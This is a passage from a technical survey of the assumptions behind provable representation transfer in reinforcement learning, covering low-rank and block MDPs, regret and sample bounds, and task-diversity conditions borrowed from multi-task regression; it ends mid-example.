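# Assumptions behind provable transfer of representations in reinforcement learning

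## What a transfer guarantee says and the four things it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions in an environment and adjusting to the rewards it collects. This takes a lot of data, much of which goes into working out which parts of a raw observation, such as a camera image, help predict what will happen next. Representational transfer means doing this work once for many tasks. The agent trains on several source tasks and learns a representation, which is a map from each state and action to a short vector of numbers called features. It then freezes the map and uses it to learn a new task, the target task, ideally with far less data than it would need starting from scratch.

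Transfer can fail because a representation learned on the wrong source tasks may discard the distinction the target task depends on. Since about 2020, theorists have been proving conditions under which a frozen representation must work, along with bounds on how much data each stage needs. The conditions are strict, and much of the research has gone into finding out which of them a proof can do without.

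### Markov decision processes: linear, low-rank and block

The theorems model an environment as a Markov decision process. An episode has $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent sees a state $s$, picks one of $A$ actions, receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. That probability depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value $V^\pi$ is the total reward it earns per episode on average. The value of a single choice also needs a name: $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ to the end for an agent that takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

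$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi_{h+1}(s').$$

The best policy takes the action with the largest optimal $Q$ value, so an agent that estimates these values well has solved the task.

An agent can keep its estimates in a table when there are a few hundred states, but this doesn't work when the states are images, because it will hardly ever see the same one twice. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites a lower bound showing that, in the general case, the reward an agent loses while learning must grow with the square root of the number of states, so avoiding this growth requires extra structure.

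Their structure is the linear Markov decision process. It has a feature map $\phi$, known to the agent, that gives a vector of $d$ numbers for each state and action, and an unknown vector $\mu_h(s')$ for each next state, such that

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi_h(s,a), \mu_h(s')\rangle .$$

The reward is linear in the features too, with some unknown weights $\theta_h$. Putting both into the Bellman equation gives

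$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = \Big\langle \phi_h(s,a),\; \theta_h + \sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\Big\rangle .$$

The right-hand entry is one vector of $d$ numbers, whatever the policy or the number of states. Estimating $Q$ therefore becomes a linear regression with $d$ unknowns, and the agent never has to learn $\mu$, which may have infinitely many free parameters. The ordinary table is the special case in which $\phi$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the slot for the given state and action and zeros elsewhere.

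A low-rank Markov decision process obeys the same equation, but the agent does not know $\phi$. The matrix of its transition probabilities, with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state, has rank at most $d$. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) notes that the problem becomes a linear one again if $\phi$ is known. In transfer, the tasks share $\phi$, and each task has its own $\mu$, called its head.

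*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) introduced the block version, in which a few hidden states generate many rich observations. For example, the hidden state $z$ might be a robot's position on a floor plan, and the observation $s$ might be its camera image. Each image comes from exactly one position, so a decoder $\psi$ exists with $\psi(s)=z$. After action $a$, the hidden state becomes $z'$ with probability $p(z'\mid z,a)$, and $z'$ then produces the image $s'$ with probability $o(s'\mid z')$. To put this in low-rank form, let $\phi(s,a)$ be the one-hot code of the pair $(\psi(s),a)$, and let the entry of $\mu(s')$ in slot $(z,a)$ be $o(s'\mid\psi(s'))\,p(\psi(s')\mid z,a)$. Then $d$ is the number of hidden states times the number of actions, and learning $\phi$ means learning to identify the position from the image.

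Low-rank processes are much more general than block processes. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) constructs environments with any number of observations and a rank as small as 2 for which every block description needs a separate hidden state for each observation. Even so, most of the counterexamples and experiments about transfer use the block version, because it lets researchers inspect the learned features and see what went wrong.

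### Two phases, two quantities

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem up in two phases. During pre-training the agent interacts with $K$ source tasks, which share $\phi$ and have heads $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, and it ends up with an estimate $\hat\phi$. During deployment it plays $T$ episodes of the target task and can no longer go back to the source tasks. A theorem then bounds two quantities. One is the number of samples the agent collects from the source tasks. The other is the regret in the target task,

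$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^\star - V^{\pi_t}\big),$$

where $V^\star$ is the value of the best policy and $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent plays in episode $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per episode goes to zero. A good theorem has a target regret close to what an agent would suffer if somebody handed it the true $\phi$, and a source bill that is large but polynomial.

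The difficulty of exploration depends on how the agent may collect data. With online access, it starts every episode from the beginning and sees only the states its own actions lead to. With generative access, it has a simulator and can draw a next state for any state and action, as often as it likes. This removes most of the difficulty of exploration. In the tabular case, Jin and colleagues note, querying every state and action uniformly leads to the most efficient algorithm. Generative access is plausible for source tasks, which are often simulations, but impossible for a physical robot or a patient.

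### What learning costs with known features

The algorithm that sets the benchmark for the target phase is LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, from the same paper by Jin and colleagues. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step to the first. At step $h$ it takes every past visit, computes the reward plus the best estimated value of the state that followed, and regresses that number on $\phi$ to get a weight vector $w_h$. Then it adds a bonus for uncertainty:

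$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{ w_h^\top\phi(s,a) + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\Big\}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past visits}}\phi\phi^\top .$$

During the episode, the agent takes the action with the largest $Q_h$. The quantity under the square root is one over the effective number of times the agent has explored the direction $\phi(s,a)$. With one-hot features it is $1/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of visits. The bonus is therefore large in directions the agent has rarely explored, which leads the agent to explore them until the bonus shrinks.

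The regret is of order $H^2 d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, where $T$ counts episodes, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. The original statement, $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, counts $T in steps, with $H$ steps per episode. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, improve the bound to $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ by weighting the regression by an estimate of how noisy each sample is. This matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Agarwal, Song and colleagues run the older algorithm in the target phase, so their result is best compared with $H^2d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$.

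Learned features are never exactly right, and the same 2019 paper accounts for this. If the true transition probabilities are within $\zeta$ of a linear function of the features at every state and action, the regret gains an extra term of order $\zeta d H^2 T$. This term grows in proportion to $T$, so it dominates the regret in a long enough deployment. It stays below the main term only while $\zeta$ is under about $\sqrt{d/T}$. Statistical error usually shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, so meeting this condition requires source data in proportion to $T$, the number of steps the agent will take with its frozen features.

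### What learning costs from scratch

An agent without transfer has to learn $\phi$ on the target task while it explores. FLAMBE, the algorithm of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, was the first to do this for low-rank processes in general with a polynomial number of samples and only standard optimisation steps. It alternates between two moves. It fits $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\mu$ to all transitions so far by maximum likelihood, and it then plans, inside the fitted model, a policy that reaches every direction of the learned features it can reach, which it uses to gather the next batch. There is no reward in any of this. The result is a model accurate enough under every policy that the agent can afterwards plan for whatever reward it likes. The number of episodes is of order

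$$\frac{d^7 A^9 H^{22}\,\log(|\Phi||\Upsilon|)}{\varepsilon^{10}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the model's predictions, and $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ are the sets of candidate feature maps and heads through which the learner searches.

REP-UCB, from *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021), greatly reduced this for a single known reward. In every round it refits the features, computes an LSVI-style bonus from them, and plans for reward plus bonus in the learned model. The published bound is for discounted rewards. *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) converts it to episodes of $H$ steps and gets order $d^4A^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$, with an additional factor logarithmic in the size of the model class.

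Comparing these bounds with LSVI-UCB's requires converting its regret into a number of episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The low-rank papers scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, which changes the figure to $d^3H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The last column below shows the bounds for a small problem with $d=A=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, omitting constants and logarithms.

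| Algorithm | Features | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | Small example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | known | $d^3H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
| REP-UCB | learned | $d^4A^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{13}$ |
| FLAMBE | learned | $d^7A^9H^{22}/\varepsilon^{10}$ | $10^{48}$ |

These are worst-case upper bounds, not forecasts, and FLAMBE's $\varepsilon$ measures prediction error rather than lost reward. But the goal of a transfer theorem is to shift the gap between the first row and the others, including the dependence on $A$ and on the size of $\Phi$, from the target task to the source tasks.

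Part of the gap comes from requiring algorithms that can run in practice. Older algorithms such as OLIVE need only about $d^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times a power of $H$, but they enumerate the candidate functions, which is infeasible for any class of interest. Later work has relaxed the requirements. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm, VoX, that needs candidates only for $\phi$ and does not have to model $\mu$. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), Liu, Xiong and colleagues study agents that must also keep a second running score above a threshold. Regret in their setting grows as $T^{3/4}$ with unknown features, compared with $\sqrt T$ with known features. They write that no matching lower bound is known for online low-rank problems with unknown features, with or without the constraint.

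The factor $\log|\Phi|$ depends on realizability, the assumption that the true features and heads belong to the classes that the learner searches. Low rank alone would not be enough, as an example from Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues shows. Take $N$ states, two actions and an episode in which the reward is 1 if the agent picks the right action in its starting state. A coin toss decides which action is right in each state. The process has rank 2, because $\phi(s,a)$ only needs to record whether $a$ is the right action in $s$. But knowing $\phi$ means knowing the right action in every state, and an agent that has seen fewer than half of the states must guess on the rest. An agent without candidate classes thus needs a number of samples proportional to $N$. A class $\Phi$ large enough to contain every possible outcome of the tosses has $2^N$ members, so $\log|\Phi|$ is also proportional to $N$.

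### Features are unique at best up to a linear map

Suppose now that the agent has unlimited data and fits the transition probabilities perfectly. It still cannot know that it has found $\phi$. Take any invertible $d\times d$ matrix $M$ and replace $\phi$ by $M\phi$ and $\mu$ by $M^{-\top}\mu$, the inverse transpose of $M$ times $\mu$. Then

$$\langle M\phi, M^{-\top}\mu\rangle = \phi^\top M^\top M^{-\top}\mu = \langle\phi,\mu\rangle ,$$

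and not a single probability has changed. With two features, for instance, let

$$\phi(s,a)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \mu(s')=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original pair gives $0.5\cdot0.2+0.5\cdot0.6=0.4$. The new features are $(0.5,\,0)$ and the new head is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, which gives $0.5\cdot0.8+0\cdot0.6=0.4$ again.

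This does not harm transfer, because any function that is linear in $\phi$ is also linear in $M\phi$, with different weights, and the target learner fits its weights from scratch. In the block version, $M$ can be any relabelling of the hidden states. For example, a learned decoder in the experiments of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) swaps hidden states 0 and 1, which still counts as the optimal decoding.

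Recovering the hidden state up to an invertible matrix $M$ is the best case. If two hidden states behave identically in a source task, the learner has no reason to tell them apart and may merge them, which no invertible matrix can undo. A subtler problem can arise with several source tasks, because $M$ is harmless only when the same matrix applies everywhere. If the learner uses one relabelling on the images of one source task and a different relabelling on the images of the next, the features work perfectly within each task but are inconsistent in a target task that mixes both sets of images.

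### The four assumptions

With realizability in the background, the guarantees rest on four assumptions.

1. All tasks, source and target, are low-rank Markov decision processes with the same features $\phi$, and differ only in their heads and rewards.
2. The source tasks are diverse enough that the target's head is a linear combination of theirs, $\mu_{\text{target}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\mu_k$, with span coefficients $\alpha_k$ of moderate size.
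3. The source data cover the features, meaning that in each source task some policy visits every direction of $\phi$.
4. The source data determine $\phi$ up to one invertible linear map that holds for all observations at once.

The second assumption is there because pre-training teaches the agent nothing about a transition that is impossible in every source task, even if it leads to a highly rewarding state in the target task. Theorists often measure diversity by the smallest singular value of the matrix of source heads, a measure taken from regression. Large coefficients mean that the target task gives a lot of weight to something rare in the source tasks, which magnifies the agent's errors there.

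For the third assumption there are two versions, and the difference between them accounts for a good share of the literature. Feature coverage asks for a policy $\pi$ such that, at every step,

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top]\big)\ \ge\ \psi\ >\ 0 ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In the block version that matrix is diagonal, and its entries are the probabilities of visiting each hidden state with each action. With ten positions and ten actions a good explorer could reach $\psi=0.01$. Observational reachability asks that every raw state and action come up with at least some minimum probability. If a million images are possible, that minimum cannot exceed one in ten million, simply because probabilities sum to one, and sample bounds that divide by it become useless. Cheng and colleagues, who assume a version of it, describe it as common in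 the literature. Agarwal, Song and colleagues also prove a theorem under it but think it generally too strong to hold in practice.

Authors seldom list the fourth assumption. It tends to appear within the proof, as something that should follow from the other three, but it does not always follow. Agarwal, Song and colleagues construct source tasks that have disjoint sets of observations and satisfy the other three assumptions, yet still leave the agent with mismatched relabellings.

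### Why regression theory does not carry over

The idea of learning shared features on several tasks came to reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where the theorems are cleaner. The usual assumption in supervised learning is that the inputs $x$ have the same distribution in every task and only the relation of the labels $y$ to $x$ changes. This generally fails in a Markov decision process, because the inputs are states, and their distribution depends on the policy and on the task's own head $\mu$. Even under the same policy, the agent will generally see different distributions of states in two tasks with different heads.

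The agent also collects its own data. It needs good features to explore widely, but it can learn them only from wide experience, so each round of fitting depends on all the earlier ones. This is manageable when the features are known, because linear regression gives an error bar at each state and action, which LSVI-UCB uses as its bonus. Uehara and colleagues explain that learned features don't allow such an error bar, because the fitted model and the true one use different vectors and there is no common direction along which to measure the gap. They can prove only that the bonus makes the model optimistic on average from the start of an episode. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), recent work has also established that learning a block process is strictly harder computationally than the regression problem with the same decoders.

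Low-rank structure does repair part of the damage, and the repair explains why feature coverage is the natural condition. Let $g(s)\ge 0$ be the error of the learned model at a state $s$, and suppose the agent has made it small on average under an exploratory policy $\rho$. What is the error under some other policy $\pi$? The state at step $h$ came from the features one step earlier, so

$$\mathbb E_\pi[g(s_h)] = \big\langle \mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})],\, v\big\rangle, \qquad v=\sum_s\mu(s)g(s).$$

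All dependence on the policy is now in one $d$-dimensional vector, of length at most 1 by the usual normalisation. And $\phi^\top v$ is just the expected error at the next state, which is small on average under $\rho$. If $\rho$ covers the features with constant $\psi$, then $v$ itself must be short, and

$$\mathbb E_\pi[g(s_h)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_\rho[g(s_h)^2]\,/\,\psi}\, .$$

The average error under one exploratory policy thus bounds the error under every policy, even those the agent has never tried, and the bound does not depend on the number of raw states. However, the argument uses the same $\mu$ on both sides, and the target task has a new head $\mu$. The bound still holds when this head is a combination of source heads, each of which contributes its own error multiplied by $|\alpha_k|$.

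## Regression with a shared representation: where the task diversity condition comes from

The diversity condition comes from supervised regression, where it is easier to follow because the learner does not have to explore. In source task $k$ the learner receives $n$ pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a list of $D$ raw numbers and

$$y = \langle w_k, \phi(x)\rangle + \text{noise}.$$

All $K$ source tasks share the feature map $\phi$, which compresses the $D$ raw numbers into $d$ features, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Each source task $k$ has its own head $w_k$, a vector of $d$ weights. The target task has the same form, with its own head $w_{\text{target}}$ and only $m$ samples.

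The learner first chooses the single feature map $\hat\phi$ and the $K$ heads that together minimise the squared error over all $nK$ source samples. It then freezes $\hat\phi$ and fits the target head by ordinary least squares, with $d$ unknowns instead of $D$.

Every source sample carries some information about $\phi$, so one would hope that the error shrinks with the total $nK$, but for some years the best general bound did not. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes proved in 2016 that the target error falls like $1/\sqrt K + 1/\sqrt m$, a bound that does not improve with more samples per source task. They assumed that tasks are drawn independently from some distribution, and under that assumption there are examples where no method does better, because a learner with unlimited data on $K$ tasks still has only $K$ draws, which may miss some kind of task.

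Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, therefore dropped the random draw and put conditions on the tasks themselves. Their main theorem is for linear features, $\phi(x)=B^\top x$, where $B$ is a $D\times d$ matrix. The columns of the $d\times K$ matrix $W$ are the source heads, each of length about 1, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in task $k$. The theorem's assumptions are as follows.

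- The inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- $\Sigma_k \succeq c\,\Sigma_{\text{target}}$ for every source task, so in any direction the source inputs vary at least $c$ times as much as the target inputs.
- $\sigma_{\min}(W)^2$ is at least of order $K/d$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The squares of the $d$ singular values add up to about $K$, so this forces them all to be about equal, and the heads point in all $d$ directions about equally.
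- The target head is random and favours no direction.

The last condition is a convenience, and the proof below shows what it is worth. If the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error on the target task is then at most of order

$$\frac{dD\log(\kappa n)}{c\,nK} + \frac{d}{m},$$

where $\kappa$ compares the largest and smallest variance of the source inputs in any direction. Regression from scratch has an error of order $D/m$.

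For example, if $D=1000$, $d=5$, $K=50$, $n=2000$, $m=100$ and $c=1$, and we ignore constants and the logarithm, both terms are 0.05, for a total of 0.1. A learner without source tasks needs 10,000 target samples instead of 100 to reach the same total. The target samples saved offset the 100,000 source samples after about ten target tasks. If the source samples would have been collected anyway, there is a net saving from the first target task.

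### How a source error becomes a target error

The proof is worth following because almost every later transfer theorem repeats it in some form. Its central object is the part of the true features that the learned ones miss. Let $r(x)$ be what remains of $\phi(x)$ after subtracting its best linear prediction from $\hat\phi(x)$, and let

$$S = \mathbb E\big[r(x)r(x)^\top\big],$$

averaged over the target's inputs. This is a $d\times d$ matrix. If $\hat\phi=M\phi$ for some invertible $M$, then $r=0$ and $S=0$, so the harmless linear ambiguity drops out by itself. In general, a task with head $w$ has an error of $w^\top S w$ even after the learner has refitted the head as well as it can. All the damage from imperfect features is in $S$, and $S$ does not depend on the task.

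On the source data, the learner's fit has a squared error no larger than that of the true features and heads, so it can only go wrong by fitting noise. The fitted and true coefficients form two $D\times K$ matrices of rank $d$, and their difference has rank at most $2d$, which leaves few ways to fit noise. Du and colleagues show that the total squared error on the source samples is at most of order $dK + dD\log(\kappa n)$. Apart from the logarithm this is the number of free parameters, $d$ for each head and $dD$ for $B$. Dividing by $n$ gives an average per sample, and dividing by $c$ converts from the source inputs to the target inputs:

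$$\sum_{k=1}^K w_k^\top S w_k \;\lesssim\; \frac{dK+dD\log(\kappa n)}{c\,n}.$$

This is where diversity comes in. The left-hand side is the trace of $S\,WW^\top$, which is at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)^2$ times the trace of $S$. So

$$\operatorname{tr} S \;\lesssim\; \frac{dK+dD\log(\kappa n)}{c\,n\,\sigma_{\min}(W)^2}.$$

A small error on the source tasks now implies that $S$ is small, so $w^\top S w$ is small for every head $w$, including heads absent from the source tasks. For a target head of length 1, the error is at most $\operatorname{tr}S$. With $\sigma_{\min}(W)^2=K/d$, this bound becomes $d^2/(cn)+d^2D\log(\kappa n)/(cnK)$, which is the version of the theorem for a fixed target. If the target head is drawn from a distribution that favours no direction, the average of $w^\top S w$ is only about $\operatorname{tr}S/d$, which removes a factor of $d$ and gives the main theorem. Fitting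 the target head adds the remaining $d/m$ term.

### Two heads that nearly coincide

Suppose $d=2$ and the two source heads are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$. (The theorem asks for at least $2d$ tasks, but two are enough to show the mechanism.) Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad WW^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.1\\0.1&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ are about 2.005 and 0.005, so $\sigma_{\min}(W)\approx\sqrt{0.005}\approx0.071$. The source tasks depend heavily on the first feature and hardly at all on the second.

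Now let the target head be $(0,1)$, which uses only the second feature. It lies in the span of the source heads, since $(0,1)=10\cdot(1,0.1)-10\cdot(1,0)$. The coefficient vector $\alpha=(-10,10)$ has length 14.1, close to $1/0.071$. The target function is ten times the difference between the two source functions, so its error is ten times the difference between their errors. Suppose the learned features reproduce each source function to within about 0.01. If the two errors agree, they cancel. If they are unrelated, the target error is about 0.14, and if they have opposite signs it is 0.2. The learner has to estimate the second feature from a small difference between two large, nearly equal quantities.

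The theorem bounds the squared error, for which the factor is $14.1^2\approx200$. This bound shrinks like $1/n$, so the same guarantee requires 200 times as much source data as it would with the heads $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

Other targets are much cheaper with the same source tasks. The head $(1,0.05)$ is the plain average of the two source heads, its coefficients are both one half, and nothing grows. In general, if $w_{\text{target}}=W\alpha$, then

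$$w_{\text{target}}^\top S\,w_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \|\alpha\|^2\sum_k w_k^\top S w_k ,$$

and the smallest singular value does not appear. It enters only as a worst case, since a target head of length 1 never needs an $\alpha$ longer than $1/\sigma_{\min}(W)$. So the singular-value condition is a guarantee for all targets at once, while the linear span condition concerns one particular target and is weaker. Theorems about low-rank processes mostly use the span version, in some cases with coefficients that vary with the next state, and some algorithms for linear bandits do without task diversity entirely.

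If the source heads are $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, the smallest singular value is zero and no amount of source data can identify the second feature. The source labels do not depend on that feature, so a learner can replace it with anything, such as a constant, and still fit every source task perfectly. The second diagonal entry of $S$ is then positive, but it does not affect the error on any source task. A target with head $(1,0)$ is still easy to learn, but a target with head $(0,1)$ gets no benefit from the source tasks.

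The distinction matters in practice because nobody knows $d$. In a neural network, $d$ is the width of a layer, which an engineer chooses, usually generously. If $d$ is set too high, the source heads cannot span all $d$ directions, and a full-rank condition fails unnecessarily. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to support requiring only that the target head lie in the span of the source heads.

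### Other losses and other heads

Linear heads and squared error made the proof above a matter of linear algebra. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define diversity without either. For any candidate feature map, refit the best possible head on each task and record the loss in excess of the truth's. Call the average over the source tasks $\bar e$, and call the worst case over all target tasks of interest $e_{\max}$. The source tasks are $(\nu,\varepsilon)$-diverse if, for every candidate map,

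$$e_{\max} \le \bar e/\nu + \varepsilon .$$

This takes the step of the proof that used diversity and turns it into a definition. With that step assumed, the transfer theorem follows from fairly standard arguments, and the target's excess loss is of order

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C(\Phi)+K\,C(F)}{nK}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m}},$$

plus $\varepsilon$, where $C(\Phi)$ and $C(F)$ measure the size of the classes of feature maps and of heads. The hard work moves into proving a value of $\nu$ for each model. For linear heads the answer is the familiar one, the smallest eigenvalue of $WW^\top/K$. In logistic regression, where the labels are yes or no, this gives

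$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{Dd^2}{nK}}+\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)+\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

against $\sqrt{D/m}$ from scratch. The generality has a cost, which the two-head example shows. There $\nu$ is 0.0025, compared with 0.5 for perpendicular heads, a factor of 200 again. But this bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so offsetting the factor takes 40,000 times as much source data instead of 200. That is a property of the upper bound, and real logistic regression may well need less.

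Tripuraneni and colleagues also treat a model in which $\phi$ is a single number and each head is an arbitrary increasing curve, so the heads don't form a matrix. For this model, they prove diversity only for targets whose curve is close to a weighted average of the source curves, with $\nu$ at least $1/K$. This is the span condition with the added requirement that the weights are positive and sum to one.

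In practice the source and target heads often differ in kind. For example, people take a network trained to classify images and replace its last layer with several new layers for a harder task. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) shows that the representation still transfers if the source tasks are diverse for their own kind of head and the target head is a smooth function of several such heads, as it is when the target network has more layers. Each of those inner heads then transfers with a small error, and because the function combining them is smooth, the error in its output is also small.

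In the opposite case, the target head is more restricted than the source heads, and transfer can fail even with perfect data. In Xu and Tewari's example, the source heads are linear, and the correct target output is the feature vector itself, with no head left to fit. The source tasks determine the features only up to a rotation, which the target learner cannot undo. So the linear ambiguity from the previous section is harmless only because the target learner there can choose any linear head.

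With nonlinear source heads, the number of source tasks needed can grow exponentially with $d$, whereas $d$ well-chosen tasks are enough with linear heads. Xu and Tewari consider heads of the form $\max(0,\langle w,z\rangle-(1-\varepsilon/2))$, where $z$ is the feature vector and both $w$ and $z$ have length at most 1. Each head is a single neural network unit with a high threshold, and it outputs zero unless $z$ lies in a small cap of the unit ball around $w$. A source task therefore provides information about only one cap, and the number of non-overlapping caps grows exponentially with $d$. They prove that for any set of up to $2^{d\log(1/\varepsilon)-1}$ such source tasks, there is a wrong feature map that fits all of them perfectly and fails on some target. For general classes, they prove a lower bound using the eluder dimension, a measure from the theory of exploration that counts how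 many inputs it takes before two functions that agree on them must agree everywhere. For diversity, they instead count how many heads it takes before two feature maps that agree on them must agree on every head.

Their simulations with ordinary networks and gradient training support the same conclusion, though they are small. With the total number of source observations held at 4,000, target error fell as the source task gained more outputs, each of which counts as a separate task. When the source heads had one to three nonlinear layers, transfer did not significantly improve on training on the target alone, and with two or three layers it did worse. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as a reason to stay with linear heads, which low-rank Markov decision processes have by definition.

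### Inputs that differ from task to task

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, as do Du and colleagues in their theorem for nonlinear features. In a standard example, all tasks use the same collection of images, and each task is to decide whether an image belongs to one particular class. Xu and Tewari keep this assumption, although it generally fails in a Markov decision process, as explained in the previous section.

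The linear theorem needs weaker assumptions because the errors of linear features depend on the inputs only through their covariance matrix. If the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary, a linear map that is accurate on the source inputs is also accurate on the target inputs. A nonlinear map can be perfect on one region of inputs and arbitrary on another, and comparing covariance matrices cannot rule this out.

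Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the assumption for nonlinear features with linear heads. They measure how far the inputs agree by a number $\mu_X$, the smallest for which

$$S_{\text{target}} \preceq \mu_X\, S_k$$

holds for every source task $k$ and every candidate feature map, where $S_k$ is the matrix $S$ from the proof above, computed with the inputs of task $k$. A second number, $\mu_F$, measures how well the source heads cover the target head. With single-number outputs it works out as $K\|\alpha\|^2$ for the shortest vector of span coefficients $\alpha$. The diversity constant is then $1/\nu=\mu_X\mu_F$. In the two-head example with equal inputs, $\mu_X=1$ and $\mu_F$ is 400 for the target $(0,1)$ but only 1 for the target $(1,0.05)$.

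Because the two kinds of coverage enter as a product, neither can make up for a lack of the other. If the source and target inputs have nothing in common, transfer generally fails even when all the heads are identical, and identical inputs do not help when the target head lies outside the span of the source heads.

In a dynamical system, the parameter to be learned can also determine the input distribution. Let a state evolve as $x'=ax+\text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1, and let the task be to predict $x'$ from $x$. In the long run $x$ has variance $1/(1-a^2)$, which is 1.3 for $a=0.5$ and 5.3 for $a=0.9$. When the source task has $a=0.5$ and the target has $a=0.9$, the input mismatch $\mu_X$ is about 4. In the other direction it is about 0.25, which helps transfer.

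Successive states in such a system also depend on one another, whereas the earlier theorems assume independent samples. One might expect that 1,000 samples from a slowly changing process are worth only, say, 100 independent ones. Zhang and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic if the influence of the past fades. Their target error is of order

$$\mu_X\mu_F\left(\frac{C(\Phi)}{nK}+\frac dn\right)$$

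when the noise has variance 1 and the target also has $n$ samples, and this is the rate for independent data. Dependence only raises the number of samples per task above which the bound starts to hold.

They also lower that threshold. Du and colleagues need more than about $D$ samples in every source task, which is strange because sharing a representation is meant to spread the samples needed for the $D$ raw dimensions over many tasks. The newer threshold is of order $d+C(\Phi)/K$. For linear features with the numbers used earlier, that is about 105 samples per task instead of 1,000, up to constants.

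Zhang and colleagues also propose measuring diversity, which has so far been assumed. For a given feature map, they fit the best head on each task and divide the average unexplained variance on the source tasks by the unexplained variance on the target. They prove that this ratio converges to the diversity for that feature map as the amount of data grows, but only for data without noise, and they expect the estimate to be biased when the data is noisy.

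The theorems still assume realizability and require the learner to find the global minimum of a problem that is usually not convex. Most importantly, none of them specifies how a learner should act so that its inputs cover what the target task will need.

### When the head is an operator

A transition model determines the average of every function of the next state, given the current one. The conditional mean operator collects these averages. It maps a function $f$ of an outcome $Y$ to the function $x\mapsto\mathbb E[f(Y)\mid X=x]$. When $X$ is the current state of a dynamical system and $Y$ is the next state, this is the system's transition operator. Applied to a value function, it gives the expected next-state value in the Bellman equation, but without actions.

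Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, a paper from September 2026, carry the diversity argument over to these operators. Let $p_k(x,y)$ be the factor by which $x$ raises or lowers the probability of $y$ in task $k$. They assume that

$$p_k(x,y)=1+\phi(x)^\top M_k\,\psi(y),$$

where all tasks share both $\phi$ and $\psi$ (up to subtracting their averages within each task) and $M_k$ is a $d\times d$ matrix. A low-rank process leaves the head $\mu_k(s')$ free to be any function of the next state. Here that function must come from the shared $\psi$, so a new task has only $d^2$ unknowns, and the learner can compute them in closed form from averages over the target data.

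Because the tasks share two sets of functions, diversity has two parts. The source tasks must use every direction of $\phi$ and also every direction of $\psi$. Chemlal and colleagues measure this by the smallest eigenvalues

$$\lambda_\phi=\lambda_{\min}\Big(\frac1K\sum_k M_kG^\psi_kM_k^\top\Big),\qquad \lambda_\psi=\lambda_{\min}\Big(\frac1K\sum_k M_k^\top G^\phi_kM_k\Big),$$

where $G^\phi_k$ and $G^\psi_k$ are the covariance matrices of the features in task $k$. One can be positive while the other is zero. Take $d=2$, identity covariances, and two source tasks with

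$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

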